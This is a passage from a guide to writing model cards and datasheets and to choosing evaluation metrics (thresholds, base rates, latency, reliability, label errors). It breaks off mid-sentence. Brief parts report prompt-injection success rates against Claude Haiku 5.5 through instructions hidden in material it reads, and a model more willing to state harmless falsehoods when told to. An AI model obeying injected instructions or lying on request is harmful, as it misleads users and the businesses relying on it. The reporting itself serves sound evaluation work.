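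Ethical considerations help a reader decide whether to use a model and with what protections. Mitchell and colleagues ask whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could affect decisions about health or safety, who might be harmed, and how likely and serious the harm would be. Developers who can't answer a question should write that they considered it and don't know.

The smile card's entry notes that the faces belong to public figures and that the developers inferred no new information about them. This covers the people in the dataset, but not the people someone might use the detector on. For example, a manager could use it to check that shop assistants keep smiling. The warning about emotion detection would not rule that out, because the manager would only be checking for smiles.

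In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) argues that the template also needs a section on security. Appel cites interviews with developers in which nearly two thirds rated security as important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. A security heading might at least prompt them to learn about these attacks. The shop would need this section, since a customer could write a message designed to trick its tool into paying a refund. But Appel also names effort as an important reason developers don't adopt documentation standards, and every extra section adds to it.

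The caveats and recommendations section should list what readers need to test before they rely on a model. This is the smile card's strongest section. The card notes that the results do not cover race or skin type, although earlier research had found large differences between such groups, and that the data has only two gender categories. It also describes a better test set, with labels for camera, lighting, humidity and skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification from dermatology. A buyer could collect photographs to match that description.

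In the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in turn refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card. According to its index of cards, the company last updated that card in December 2025, seven months before it published the robotics card. Cross-references save repetition when two models share faults, but a robot can fail in ways that a chatbot can't, and readers have no way to know whether anyone checked for those failures.

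### When nobody can list the uses

Unlike a smile detector, which has one job, a general-purpose language model can write a poem, refund an order or summarise a contract. Its developer cannot list every use in advance, so many developers refer to a usage policy instead. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has a short section that links to its Usage Policy, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers intended use in a footnote that links to OpenAI's own policy. Google DeepMind names some uses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but they are broad, such as "coding tasks" and "multi-week enterprise processes".

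The shop's buyer can learn from a usage policy that customer service is allowed, but not whether the model does it well. The smile card's warning about emotion detection, by contrast, concerns what the model can do. Developers of general-purpose models can still make statements of that kind if they describe inputs, conditions and typical behavior instead of jobs.

Inputs are the easiest part of a model card to fill in. On its page for Google's open model Gemma 4, the chip company NVIDIA says that the 31B version accepts up to 60 seconds of video at one frame per second. It also recommends low image settings for captions and high ones for small print. Both pieces of advice apply whatever the user is trying to do.

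A model card can break down results by conditions of use instead of the demographic groups in the original template. Anthropic (2026) reports how often attackers could take control of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, with instructions hidden in the material it reads. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 4.0% of the time when the model worked through software tools and 24.4% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections in its products, so the real rates may be lower. The gap still gives the shop a good reason to connect Haiku directly to its order system instead of letting it click through the staff's order page. A developer could use this result to write an out-of-scope entry without knowing about the shop.

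Another condition is reasoning effort, meaning how much thinking the model does before it answers. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plots results at several effort levels so that a buyer who needs quick replies can look at the low end of the curve.

Habits are tendencies that appear in many kinds of work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the twin of Fable 5.1, is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something false if the lie seems fairly harmless. This matters to a shop whose instructions still mention last month's discount. OpenAI tested whether its models could finish a task correctly without overwriting a user's changes. On a measure that combined the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in the family, scored 0.44 and Luna, the cheapest, scored 0.32. OpenAI designed the test to be hard, so these scores don't show how often the models fail in everyday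 use. Even so, the shop's card for a tool built on Luna could reasonably include the instruction "Do not let the tool edit an order while a member of staff has it open."

### Two pages or two hundred

Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards of one to two pages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card has 80 numbered pages, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has 212. Most of the extra pages cover topics outside the nine parts. In Anthropic's card, the entries on training data and usage policy fit on pages 11 and 12. The same card has 49 pages on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developers intend, 40 on capabilities and 27 on the possible welfare of the model. More than half of OpenAI's card deals with severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

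Readers who study those risks want the detail. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. But in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the even longer Fable 5 card, thezvi admits to skipping parts. If a devoted reader of system cards skips pages, a shop's buyer will skip nearly all of them. None of the section headings in the Fable 5.1 card mention customer service.

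Long documents also leave more room for mistakes. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". It also corrected the effort level listed as best for Fable 5 on Vending-Bench, a test of running a vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". A buyer who had relied on the first version might have paid for extra effort that made the results worse.

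A short card can summarize a long one. Anthropic publishes a summary table for each recent model, with fixed fields such as release date, training data and acceptable uses. It also explains selected test results in plain language and often cites the section of the system card that has the details. This suits a buyer much better than 200 pages. But the two fields the shop needs most contain only references. The capabilities field refers to Section 8 of the system card, and the acceptable uses field refers to the Usage Policy.

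### Fixed fields or free prose

Fixed fields make it easy to compare two cards and to notice a blank. Prose has more room to explain reasons, such as why smile labels do not measure emotion, but readers may not notice what a writer has left out. The Comprehensive Responsible AI Model Card Framework (CRAI-MCF), which Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) present in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, relies on fixed fields about as heavily as a card can.

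They collected 240 popular, recently active projects from Hugging Face, GitHub and Kaggle, and broke the documentation into the smallest separate items they could. A citation, for example, became an author, a title and a year. After merging duplicates they had 217 items, which they sorted into eight modules: model details, model use, data, training, performance and limitations, feedback, broader implications, and more information. Feedback, which covers ways to report errors and incidents, has no section of its own in the 2019 template.

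Yang and colleagues also tried to define how much documentation is enough. Each item gets a weight equal to the share of the 240 projects that include it. A module passes if the weights of its completed items add up to at least:

baseline = total weight of the module × (its share of all completed entries + its share of all items) ÷ 2

In their example, a module has a total weight of 2.4 and shares of 0.18 and 0.14, so its baseline is 0.384. Three completed items with weights of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05 add up to 0.26, which is below the baseline. Two more items, with weights of 0.08 and 0.06, raise the total to 0.40, so the module passes.

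This is a low bar, since the module in the example passes with about a sixth of its total weight. The shares of the eight modules add up to 1, so the average module needs only an eighth. The weights also favour items that most developers already include. Yang and colleagues say that the weights do not measure importance, but they recommend filling in the heaviest items first. A team in a hurry could therefore pass without filling in a rare but vital item, such as the smile card's warning about skin type. An entry also counts towards the score even if it is wrong.

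Yang and colleagues then showed 23 volunteers from industry and academia the original documents for three models (general, medical and creative) alongside versions in the new format. The volunteers found the new version better for understanding the model quickly in 58 of 62 answers, and preferred to consult it in 61 of 63. When asked how much detail they wanted, 15 of the 23 chose one of the two most detailed of five levels, so they did not simply want shorter documents.

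The pilot was small, and Yang and colleagues did not randomise the order of the documents. They also measured preference, not whether anyone chose a better model as a result.

In a separate exercise, they converted seven documents to the new format, once by hand and once with GPT-4o, and kept every fact. This cut the prose by about 38% on average. They acknowledge that some of that drop was inevitable, because a labelled field doesn't need a full sentence. The result still suggests that much of the text in ordinary cards is connecting prose and repeated warnings. A writer could cut those and use the space to explain the reasons behind each out-of-scope entry.

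## Measuring how a model will perform in use

Even a careful model card describes how a model did on its developer's tests. The shop's buyer usually has to measure how it will do on the shop's own messages. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to choose metrics that reflect a model's likely real-world impact. Choosing such metrics is easier for anyone who first writes down what decision the model's output will lead to and which mistakes would be expensive. The table follows that order for two of the shop's tools.

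| Step | Tool that flags urgent messages | Tool that issues refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision | Which messages staff read first | Whether to pay a customer, and how much |
| List the costly errors | A report of a stolen card goes unread; staff waste time on harmless messages | The tool pays a thief, refuses an honest customer or stops halfway |
| Choose the measures | Recall, precision and flags per day | Requests completed correctly, wrong payments per 1,000 requests, reliability, cost and waiting time |
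| Test on similar material | A random sample of recent messages | Past requests, replayed on a copy of the order system |
| Report the uncertainty | An interval for each rate and each group of customers | An interval based on the number of different requests |

The decision comes first because one model can serve several decisions. If staff eventually read every message and the flags only change the order, a missed urgent message waits a few hours. If the shop later sends an automatic reply to everything the tool doesn't flag, nobody reads the missed message, and a recall of 80% becomes much harder to accept. The best measure can change too. Staff who have time for only 50 messages each morning need the 50 highest-scoring messages to include as many urgent ones as possible. The buyer can count the urgent messages among those 50, without setting a threshold.

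The test messages should be a random sample of what the tool will receive, including typing errors and angry one-word replies. A folder of cases that staff have already escalated is a poor substitute, even though the labels exist, because it contains few harmless messages, and those few are unusual. It also helps to have two members of staff label the same hundred messages separately. If they disagree about ten of them, a gap of two or three points between models probably doesn't mean much.

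### Choosing a threshold by cost

Developers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* uses F1 to compare models that check content against a written policy. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, with about 120 billion and about 20 billion parameters, both scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test. On another test, ToxicChat, the smaller version scored slightly higher, 79.9% to 79.3%. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the larger version is not worth paying for on similar material.

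F1 is less useful for setting a threshold, because it fixes the relative importance of the two kinds of error regardless of their consequences. The two thresholds from the shop's test of 1,000 messages show the problem.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 90 | 27 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The higher threshold has the better F1 score. Let m be the loss from missing an urgent message and w the loss from checking a harmless one. The lower threshold leads to a smaller total loss if 20m + 90w is less than 40m + 27w, that is, if m is more than 3.15 times w. Missing a report of a stolen card is surely worse than checking three harmless messages, so the shop should choose the lower threshold despite its worse F1 score.

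The answer also depends on how common urgent messages are. If only 2% are urgent, the lower threshold misses 4 per 1,000 and wrongly flags 98, while the higher one misses 8 and wrongly flags about 29. The lower threshold is then worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 17 wasted looks. With b for the base rate, the general rule is:

break-even m ÷ w = (difference in false positive rate ÷ difference in recall) × (1 − b) ÷ b

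A developer who knows neither a customer's costs nor its base rate can't choose the best threshold for that customer. But the developer can publish recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds, and the customer can use them with its own costs and base rate to choose one.

### Why precision does not carry over

If r is recall and f is the false positive rate, the earlier formula for precision becomes rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)). The term rb is the share of all material that the model flags correctly, and f(1 − b) is the share that it flags by mistake. For example, a model with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% might be run on a million items.

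| Base rate | True cases found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The model is identical in every row. As true cases become rarer there are fewer of them to find, while the number of harmless items that could trigger a false flag barely changes. The same formula in terms of odds makes this easier to see:

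odds that a flag is correct = (r ÷ f) × odds before the flag

Here r ÷ f is 90, so a flag always multiplies the odds that an item is a true case by 90. If half the items are true cases, the odds rise from 1:1 to 90:1. If one item in a thousand is a true case, they rise from 1:999 to about 1:11.

Developers often test on a set with roughly equal numbers of true and harmless cases, to make good use of the scarce true cases. The precision they measure can be accurate for that set but far higher than any customer will get.

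This model would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, an eleventh of its current rate, to reach even 50% precision at a base rate of 0.1%. A rate that low is hard to measure because ten thousand harmless test items would produce about nine false flags, enough for only a rough estimate.

Recall and the false positive rate usually vary less between settings than precision does, but they can also change. A model that detects child abuse images will probably make more mistakes on a site full of family photographs than on one for used cars. The formula gives a good forecast only if the true cases and the harmless ones resemble those in the test.

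### OpenAI's card for an image classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Organisations already find known images through hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of verified material. A classifier can also find images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the classifier alongside guidance for developers and support for investigators.

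OpenAI (2026) documented the classifier in a model card, with sections on intended uses, training data, tests on stored images, tests on live material, demographic groups and known limitations. The card is the first for any classifier of this kind, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software, has some interest in the classifier's success because it has connected the classifier to its own review tool, Coop.

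The intended use is fairly narrow. OpenAI gives access only to approved organisations, which must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. A person therefore looks at each flagged image. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to give reviewers tools that protect their well-being and limit unnecessary exposure to harmful material. Precision affects how many images reviewers must view and how long the work takes.

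But organisations use classifiers of this kind for several decisions, including filtering uploads, analysing reported content and deciding which cases to handle first. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) argues that published performance figures help organisations set thresholds and decide when to involve a person. Material that users have already reported should have a much higher base rate than ordinary uploads, so more of the items the same classifier flags would be true cases. Running hash matching first lowers the classifier's precision, even though the classifier is no worse, because removing known images leaves fewer true cases to find.

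### Offline and online tests

An offline test runs a model on stored examples whose correct answers the testers already know, so they can calculate recall and the false positive rate. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases for training and testing, and the card reports results on photographs and on AI-generated images. The weakness of an offline test is that the testers set the base rate when they assemble the examples. The card explains why precision on these held-out images can be very different from precision on real traffic, as ROOST points out.

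An online test uses the material that a working service receives, so the base rate is realistic, but nobody knows in advance which images are true cases. Reviewers can work out precision by checking every flagged image. To measure recall, they would also have to search the images that the classifier did not flag. With the figures in the last row of the table above, they would have to look at about 10,000 unflagged images, on average, to find each true case that the classifier missed.

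A comparison with an older tool avoids much of that work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate, based on images users had uploaded, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse.

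These two results are nearly equivalent. If the number of abusive images found stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52% of its earlier level, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. Precision can't exceed 100%, so the older tool's precision on this material must have been about 52% or lower.

The relative figures could mean very different workloads, though. If the older tool was right 5% of the time, the new one is right about 10%, and reviewers see about half as many harmless images as before. If the older tool was right 40% of the time, the new one is right about 77%, and reviewers see a fifth as many. A platform deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the absolute precision on material like its own.

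"Roughly the same number" also does not show how many abusive images the two tools missed. If each found 60 of every 100 abusive images, the comparison would look just as good as if each had found 95.

The comparison is still a sensible basis for choosing a classifier and a threshold. Since the number of abusive images found stayed roughly constant, OpenAI didn't get the improvement just by raising the threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues say the card gives substantial detail on how precision and recall trade off, and the card also has a section on how OpenAI selected the version it released. A platform with spare reviewers could use the improvement differently, by accepting more flags to find more abuse.

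### Three partner tests, three different fractions

OpenAI also published results from early partners. Newsroom America lists three partners: fal, which hosts image and video generators; invideo AI, which makes a video generator; and SafetyKit, which sells software for reviewing content.

| Partner | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | 72% | Share of high-confidence flags that reviewers confirmed as new abuse material |
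| invideo AI | 1 in 4 | Share of flagged cases that led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | 90% | Share of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children that the classifier detected |

The companies' figures measure different things, so they don't show that the classifier worked best for SafetyKit and worst for invideo AI. The figure from fal is a precision, and it covers only the flags in which the classifier was most confident. SafetyKit's is a recall for one type of image, and a classifier could reach 90% recall while raising any number of false alarms. The figure from invideo AI depends partly on the company's rules about bans, because a case could have been flagged correctly without leading to one.

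The results are useful to organisations that resemble one of the partners. For example, a service that hosts image generators can learn something from fal's 72%, particularly if it plans to act only on high-confidence flags. To interpret any percentage in a card, a buyer needs to know its numerator and denominator and where the test material came from.

### Unequal recall

The card's most important result is its breakdown of recall by racial group. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Misses matter most to the children, and the classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, which is 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%).

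Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that, if the test images are true to life, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI for revealing the difference and say that it should now investigate the causes and demonstrate an improvement. The card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children.

The remedy depends on the cause. The training data may contain too few images of Black children, which more data could fix. The tags may be unreliable, since they record an estimate of race rather than what people said about themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves or, failing that, stating clearly that the labels are someone's perception. Rodriguez and colleagues add that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image model responds to.

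Age could also account for part of the difference. If the images tagged as Black included more very young children, the classifier would do worse on them for that reason alone. Results for each combination of race and age would show whether this is so. The misses would be just as serious whatever the explanation, but knowing the cause would help OpenAI decide where to start fixing them.

A platform that learns of the difference can act before anyone finds the cause. It could lower the threshold for all images and accept the extra review work, or put more effort into user reports and other signals that don't depend on the classifier. It would have had no reason to do either if it had seen only an overall recall figure. Mitchell and colleagues mention a similar failure in car safety, where crash tests began to use dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that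 women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries.

### How small groups widen the intervals

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how wide the interval for a small group will be. For a rate p measured on n examples, the 95% confidence interval extends in each direction by about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The next table applies this to the rates in OpenAI's card, using invented group sizes to show how much size matters. The last column compares recalls of 61.3% and 84.5%, assuming both groups have the same number of images.

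| Abusive images per group | Interval around 61.3% | Interval around the 23-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44% to 79% | 1 to 45 points |
| 100 | 52% to 71% | 11 to 35 points |
| 1,000 | 58% to 64% | 19 to 27 points |

With 30 images in each group, the true difference between groups could be trivial or enormous, but with 1,000, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the measured difference. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many examples, so precise results for small groups soon require a lot of data. Only the true cases count towards recall, however many harmless examples the test includes.

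Readers often compare two groups by checking whether their intervals overlap, which can mislead them. With 30 images per group, the interval around 84.5% runs from about 72% to 97% and overlaps the one around 61.3%, but the interval around the difference narrowly excludes zero. A card that compares groups should give intervals for the differences between them.

The shop can use the formula to plan its own test. To measure a recall of about 80% to within five points, it needs 246 urgent messages. If 2% of messages are urgent, staff would have to label about 12,300 randomly chosen messages. To measure recall as precisely for business customers, who send 6% of the messages, they would have to label about 205,000, assuming the same share of those customers' messages are urgent.

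A more practical method is to measure recall on a collection of urgent messages from business customers, measure the false positive rate on a separate sample of their harmless ones, and calculate precision from those two rates and the real base rate. If the shop's staff find the urgent messages by searching for words such as "stolen", they will collect the easy cases and the measured recall will be too high.

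When even this is impractical, the card should give the counts. Readers can tell from "The tool found 7 of 9 urgent messages from business customers" that the result rests on very little data, which they can't tell from "78% recall". Either is still better than giving only an overall average, which hides the group's result altogether.

### Why other developers published nothing

Seven months before OpenAI's release, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that no one could say how well child safety classifiers worked. Buyers often couldn't find out whether a product was trained on confirmed abuse material or combined a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined method can miss images where the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. François and colleagues reported that safety teams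 without this information set thresholds incorrectly, put human reviewers in the wrong places and sometimes gave up on the tools.

Competition had not forced companies to publish model cards, because fewer than five sold classifiers for unseen abuse images and switching between them was expensive. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism and even legal liability, because an honest card shows how a product fails to protect some children. That fear seems reasonable. A company that publishes a recall of 61.3% for one group creates written evidence that it knew about the problem, which a rival with a worse product can avoid by not publishing a card.

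The same imbalance affects buyers. A platform that saw OpenAI's figures might choose a competitor with no known weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other classifiers to have similar biases, since researchers have found them for years in text moderation and image filtering, but they can't check without the competitors' figures. François and colleagues call this a "tragedy of first movers", in which no developer publishes because each is waiting for another to provide a comparison.

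One objection to publishing a model's weaknesses is that offenders could use them to avoid detection. François and colleagues answer that security experts have largely rejected secrecy as a sole defence in favour of several layers of protection, because attackers find the weaknesses anyway. The comparison with security is imperfect, since a software company can often fix a flaw before announcing it, while a difference in recall may take months of new training to reduce. Still, platforms need to know about a weakness to compensate for it, and recall by group gives an offender little practical help.

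Another objection is that no standard test exists, since possessing the images is illegal in most places. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a verified test set on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and receive results by content type and demographic group, without seeing the images. OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of existing detection tools. In the meantime, ROOST's Coop shows a model card for every outside classifier connected to it and leaves fields empty if the developer hasn't supplied the information.

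### Cost per completed task

Agents and language models need some further measures, because they take varying amounts of time and money and may not finish the job. Providers quote prices per token, but the shop pays for solved problems:

cost per completed task = total spending on all attempts ÷ number of tasks completed correctly

In Amazon's coding test, the cost per success was $2.16 for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi cost 12% more per attempt but 25% more per success. Readers can calculate the cost per success from any leaderboard that lists accuracy and total cost, as the HAL team's does.

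The total should include everything the shop pays for, such as repeated attempts, searches and the staff who finish what the agent could not. Suppose an agent costs $0.10 per request and completes 85% of them, and staff handle the rest at $4 each. The agent's cost per completed request is about $0.12, but the average cost of resolving a request is $0.70. An agent that cost twice as much and completed 90% would lower the average to $0.60. Neither average includes the damage from a wrong refund, which the buyer must add separately, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

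### Latency percentiles

An average waiting time can hide delays that many customers will notice. If 90 of 100 replies arrive in 2 seconds and the other 10 take 30, the average is 4.8 seconds, which no customer experiences. Percentiles describe the waits better. The median, or 50th percentile, is 2 seconds, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of replies arrive, is 30 seconds.

The share of customers who get a slow reply is also higher than the share of replies that are slow. If one reply in ten is slow and a conversation has ten replies, about 65% of customers will get at least one slow reply, provided the delays are independent. If one reply in a hundred is slow, nearly 10% will. An agent that calls a model several times before it answers has the same problem within a single reply.

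MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, sets its limits at the 99th percentile for this reason. Its interactive test with Llama 2 70B, introduced in April 2025, required the first token within 450 milliseconds and allowed at most 40 milliseconds for each later token. A 200-token reply at those limits takes a little over 8 seconds, but the customer can start reading almost at once. The time to the first token therefore matters most in a chat window, while the total time to complete the task matters more for an agent that must finish a refund before it says anything useful.

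The buyer should measure both at the shop's busiest hour, with messages of normal length. Extra reasoning also takes time. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard lists the time and computing power the model can need as one of two specific limitations. The other is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. A shop with plenty of labelled messages might therefore get more accurate results, using less time and computing power, from a small dedicated classifier.

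### Energy per request

Published energy figures depend on what the company counts. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. This estimate included the AI chips, the other parts of the servers, idle machines kept ready for demand, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the active AI chips gave 0.10 watt-hours. A company that used the narrower method could appear more than twice as efficient without saving any energy.

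The choice of average also matters, because a median describes a typical prompt, while total consumption depends on the mean, which a few very long requests can raise considerably. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain the method. Nobody can tell from these two figures which company's model uses less energy. Both also predate the agents of 2026, which may work for many minutes on one request.

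An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware can calculate the energy used per request by measuring the power a server draws and dividing it by the number of requests handled per second. A server that draws 6 kilowatts while handling 20 requests a second uses about 0.08 watt-hours per request. If it draws 3 kilowatts at night while handling 2 requests a second, each request uses about 0.42 watt-hours, five times as much. A model card should therefore state the hardware, the load and the length of the requests along with the energy figure.

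If the shop buys access through a provider, it can't take these measurements itself, but it can make a rough estimate. At Google's median energy use per prompt, 100,000 conversations of ten prompts each would use 240 kilowatt-hours, about what an average American home uses in eight days. Energy use is unlikely to determine the shop's choice of model for ordinary chat, though it could matter more for long agent tasks.

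### Reliability over repeated runs

A language model can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task a minute later. If each run has a 90% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 43%. Yao and colleagues built this measure into τ-bench and call it pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for the same model pass@8 is almost 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit a shop that uses a model to issue refunds, because the shop can't issue the same refund eight times and keep the best result.

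The 43% figure also holds only if every task is equally hard. An agent with a 90% average would have a pass^8 of 43% if it succeeded nine times in ten at every task, but 90% if it always succeeded at 90% of tasks and never at the rest. In the original τ-bench results from 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on average, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks fairly reliably and almost never completed others.

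That difference affects what the shop should do. If the agent always fails when an order has two delivery addresses, the developer can list this on the card as an out-of-scope use and the shop can send those orders to staff. If it fails at random on one order in ten, no such rule will help, so the shop needs to check every refund.

To estimate pass^8, testers run each task more than eight times and calculate the probability that eight of those runs, chosen at random, all succeeded. If a task succeeds in nine of ten runs, 9 of the 45 possible sets of eight contain only successes, so it scores 20%. Another task with the same underlying success rate of 90% may succeed in all ten runs and score 100%. Scores for single tasks are very noisy, but their average over many such tasks is close to the correct value of 43% (0.9^8).

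Repeated runs don't replace a variety of tasks. Fifty requests with eight runs each produce 400 results, but if the agent tends to repeat its mistakes, those results contain much less information than 400 different requests would. Testers who calculate confidence intervals by resampling should resample whole requests, keeping all eight runs of each together. Ruling out rare disasters takes the most tests. If the tool makes no wrong payments in 100 different test refunds, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and it would take about 3,000 refunds without a mistake to lower that limit to 0.1%.

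## Writing datasheets for training and test data

Error rates and pass rates depend on the test items and the labels treated as correct answers, so readers need to know where both came from. Gebru and colleagues sort a datasheet's questions into seven groups that follow the dataset's lifecycle.

"Datasheets for Datasets" includes a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that researchers use to test face recognition. The table gives some of the answers.

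| Group | When to answer | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | While planning | For testing whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person |
| Composition | After collecting the data | 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 77.5% are male and 83.5% White |
| Collection process | After collecting the data | Software gathered the pictures from online news; nobody asked the subjects for consent |
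| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | After those tasks | A program found the faces; a person removed false detections and took the names from captions |
| Uses | Before release | Not for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement |
| Distribution | Before release | Free to download since October 2007; no licence; newspapers hold the copyright |
| Maintenance | Before release | The University of Massachusetts hosts it, lists errors and announces changes by email |

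The paper gives no specific time for answering the questions on motivation and uses, so those two rows follow its general rule that creators answer each group of questions at the matching stage.

One maintenance question, about limits on how long creators may keep people's data, shows why they should still read the whole list at the start. Suppose the shop wants to fine-tune a model on old chats but has promised customers that it will delete every chat after two years. If it reads the question before training, it can leave out the chats that are about to expire. Otherwise, it may end up with a model trained on chats it had to delete.

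### Answers that help a reader

Gebru and colleagues tested their early drafts with product teams. The teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical matters, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced the questions about legal compliance with factual ones. A dataset's creator has to state whether people consented, and in what words, but doesn't have to judge whether the collection was lawful.

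The sample datasheet has some weak answers. One question is whether the dataset contains sensitive data, such as racial origin. The answer is only that it contains no confidential information, because everything came from news stories. But the same datasheet includes a racial breakdown, which crowd workers later estimated from the photographs, and notes that every face has a name attached. A better answer would state those facts and explain what someone could do with them.

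Other answers are "Unknown", including whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the project. Gebru and colleagues hadn't made the dataset and were working years later from papers and a website. Costa-jussà, Creus and colleagues (2020), in *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets*, had the same difficulty when they documented two popular translation datasets as users. They dropped every question on preprocessing and those on who collected the data, when, and for what pay, because an outsider would rarely know. Creators can answer such questions in minutes while the work is fresh. Gebru and colleagues also want people, not software, to write the answers, because part of the purpose is to make people think about them.

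### What the test set's datasheet adds to a score

A leaderboard might show that a program matches 99% of the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The datasheet shows that this result is mostly about white men in news photographs. Only 1.57% of the people, or about 90, appeared to be 20 or younger. A program could fail on every pair that includes one of them and lose only two or three percentage points. The dataset also has few side views, because the program that found the faces was bad at detecting them. A school would therefore learn almost nothing from the 99% about how well the program would recognise pupils in a corridor.

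The datasheet also explains how to use the test. Developers may try their programs on one part of the data, called View 1, as often as they like. They should test only the final model on View 2, in ten rounds, and report the average accuracy with its standard error. A developer who kept adjusting a program until it did well on View 2 would get an inflated score.

Another composition question covers errors, noise and duplicates. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, the creators list a few wrongly matched pairs, but other test sets have far more errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories and finds that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. It also discusses a model with a published score of 98.8%. If the test portion has the same share of wrong labels, a model that always chose the right category would score only 89.5%, and a leaderboard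 would rank it far below the published model. In that case, the published model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels to reach its score.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that creators often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy their labelling errors. It uses the pattern of models' answers to flag suspect items. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. If a datasheet names the source datasets, a reader can check whether their known errors carried over.

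Finally, the datasheet should identify the version of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 version of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338 in the test.

Correcting even one problem can change a model's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier fix in which the group corrected the wording of one problem and reran every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Tier 4 had about 50 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

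### When wrong labels outweigh a lead

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and its datasheet reports that 3% of the labels are wrong but doesn't list which ones. Model A scores 91.0% and Model B scores 90.2%. The leaderboard shows only the first row of this table, and the other rows give one possible explanation of it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 910 | 902 |
| Wrong labels it reproduces (of 30) | 20 | 5 |
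| Right answers on the 970 correctly labelled items | 890 | 897 |
| Right answers on the 30 mislabelled items | 4 | 20 |
| Score with every label corrected | 894 | 917 |

Model B is better by 2.3 points, although Model A leads the published ranking by 0.8. In general:

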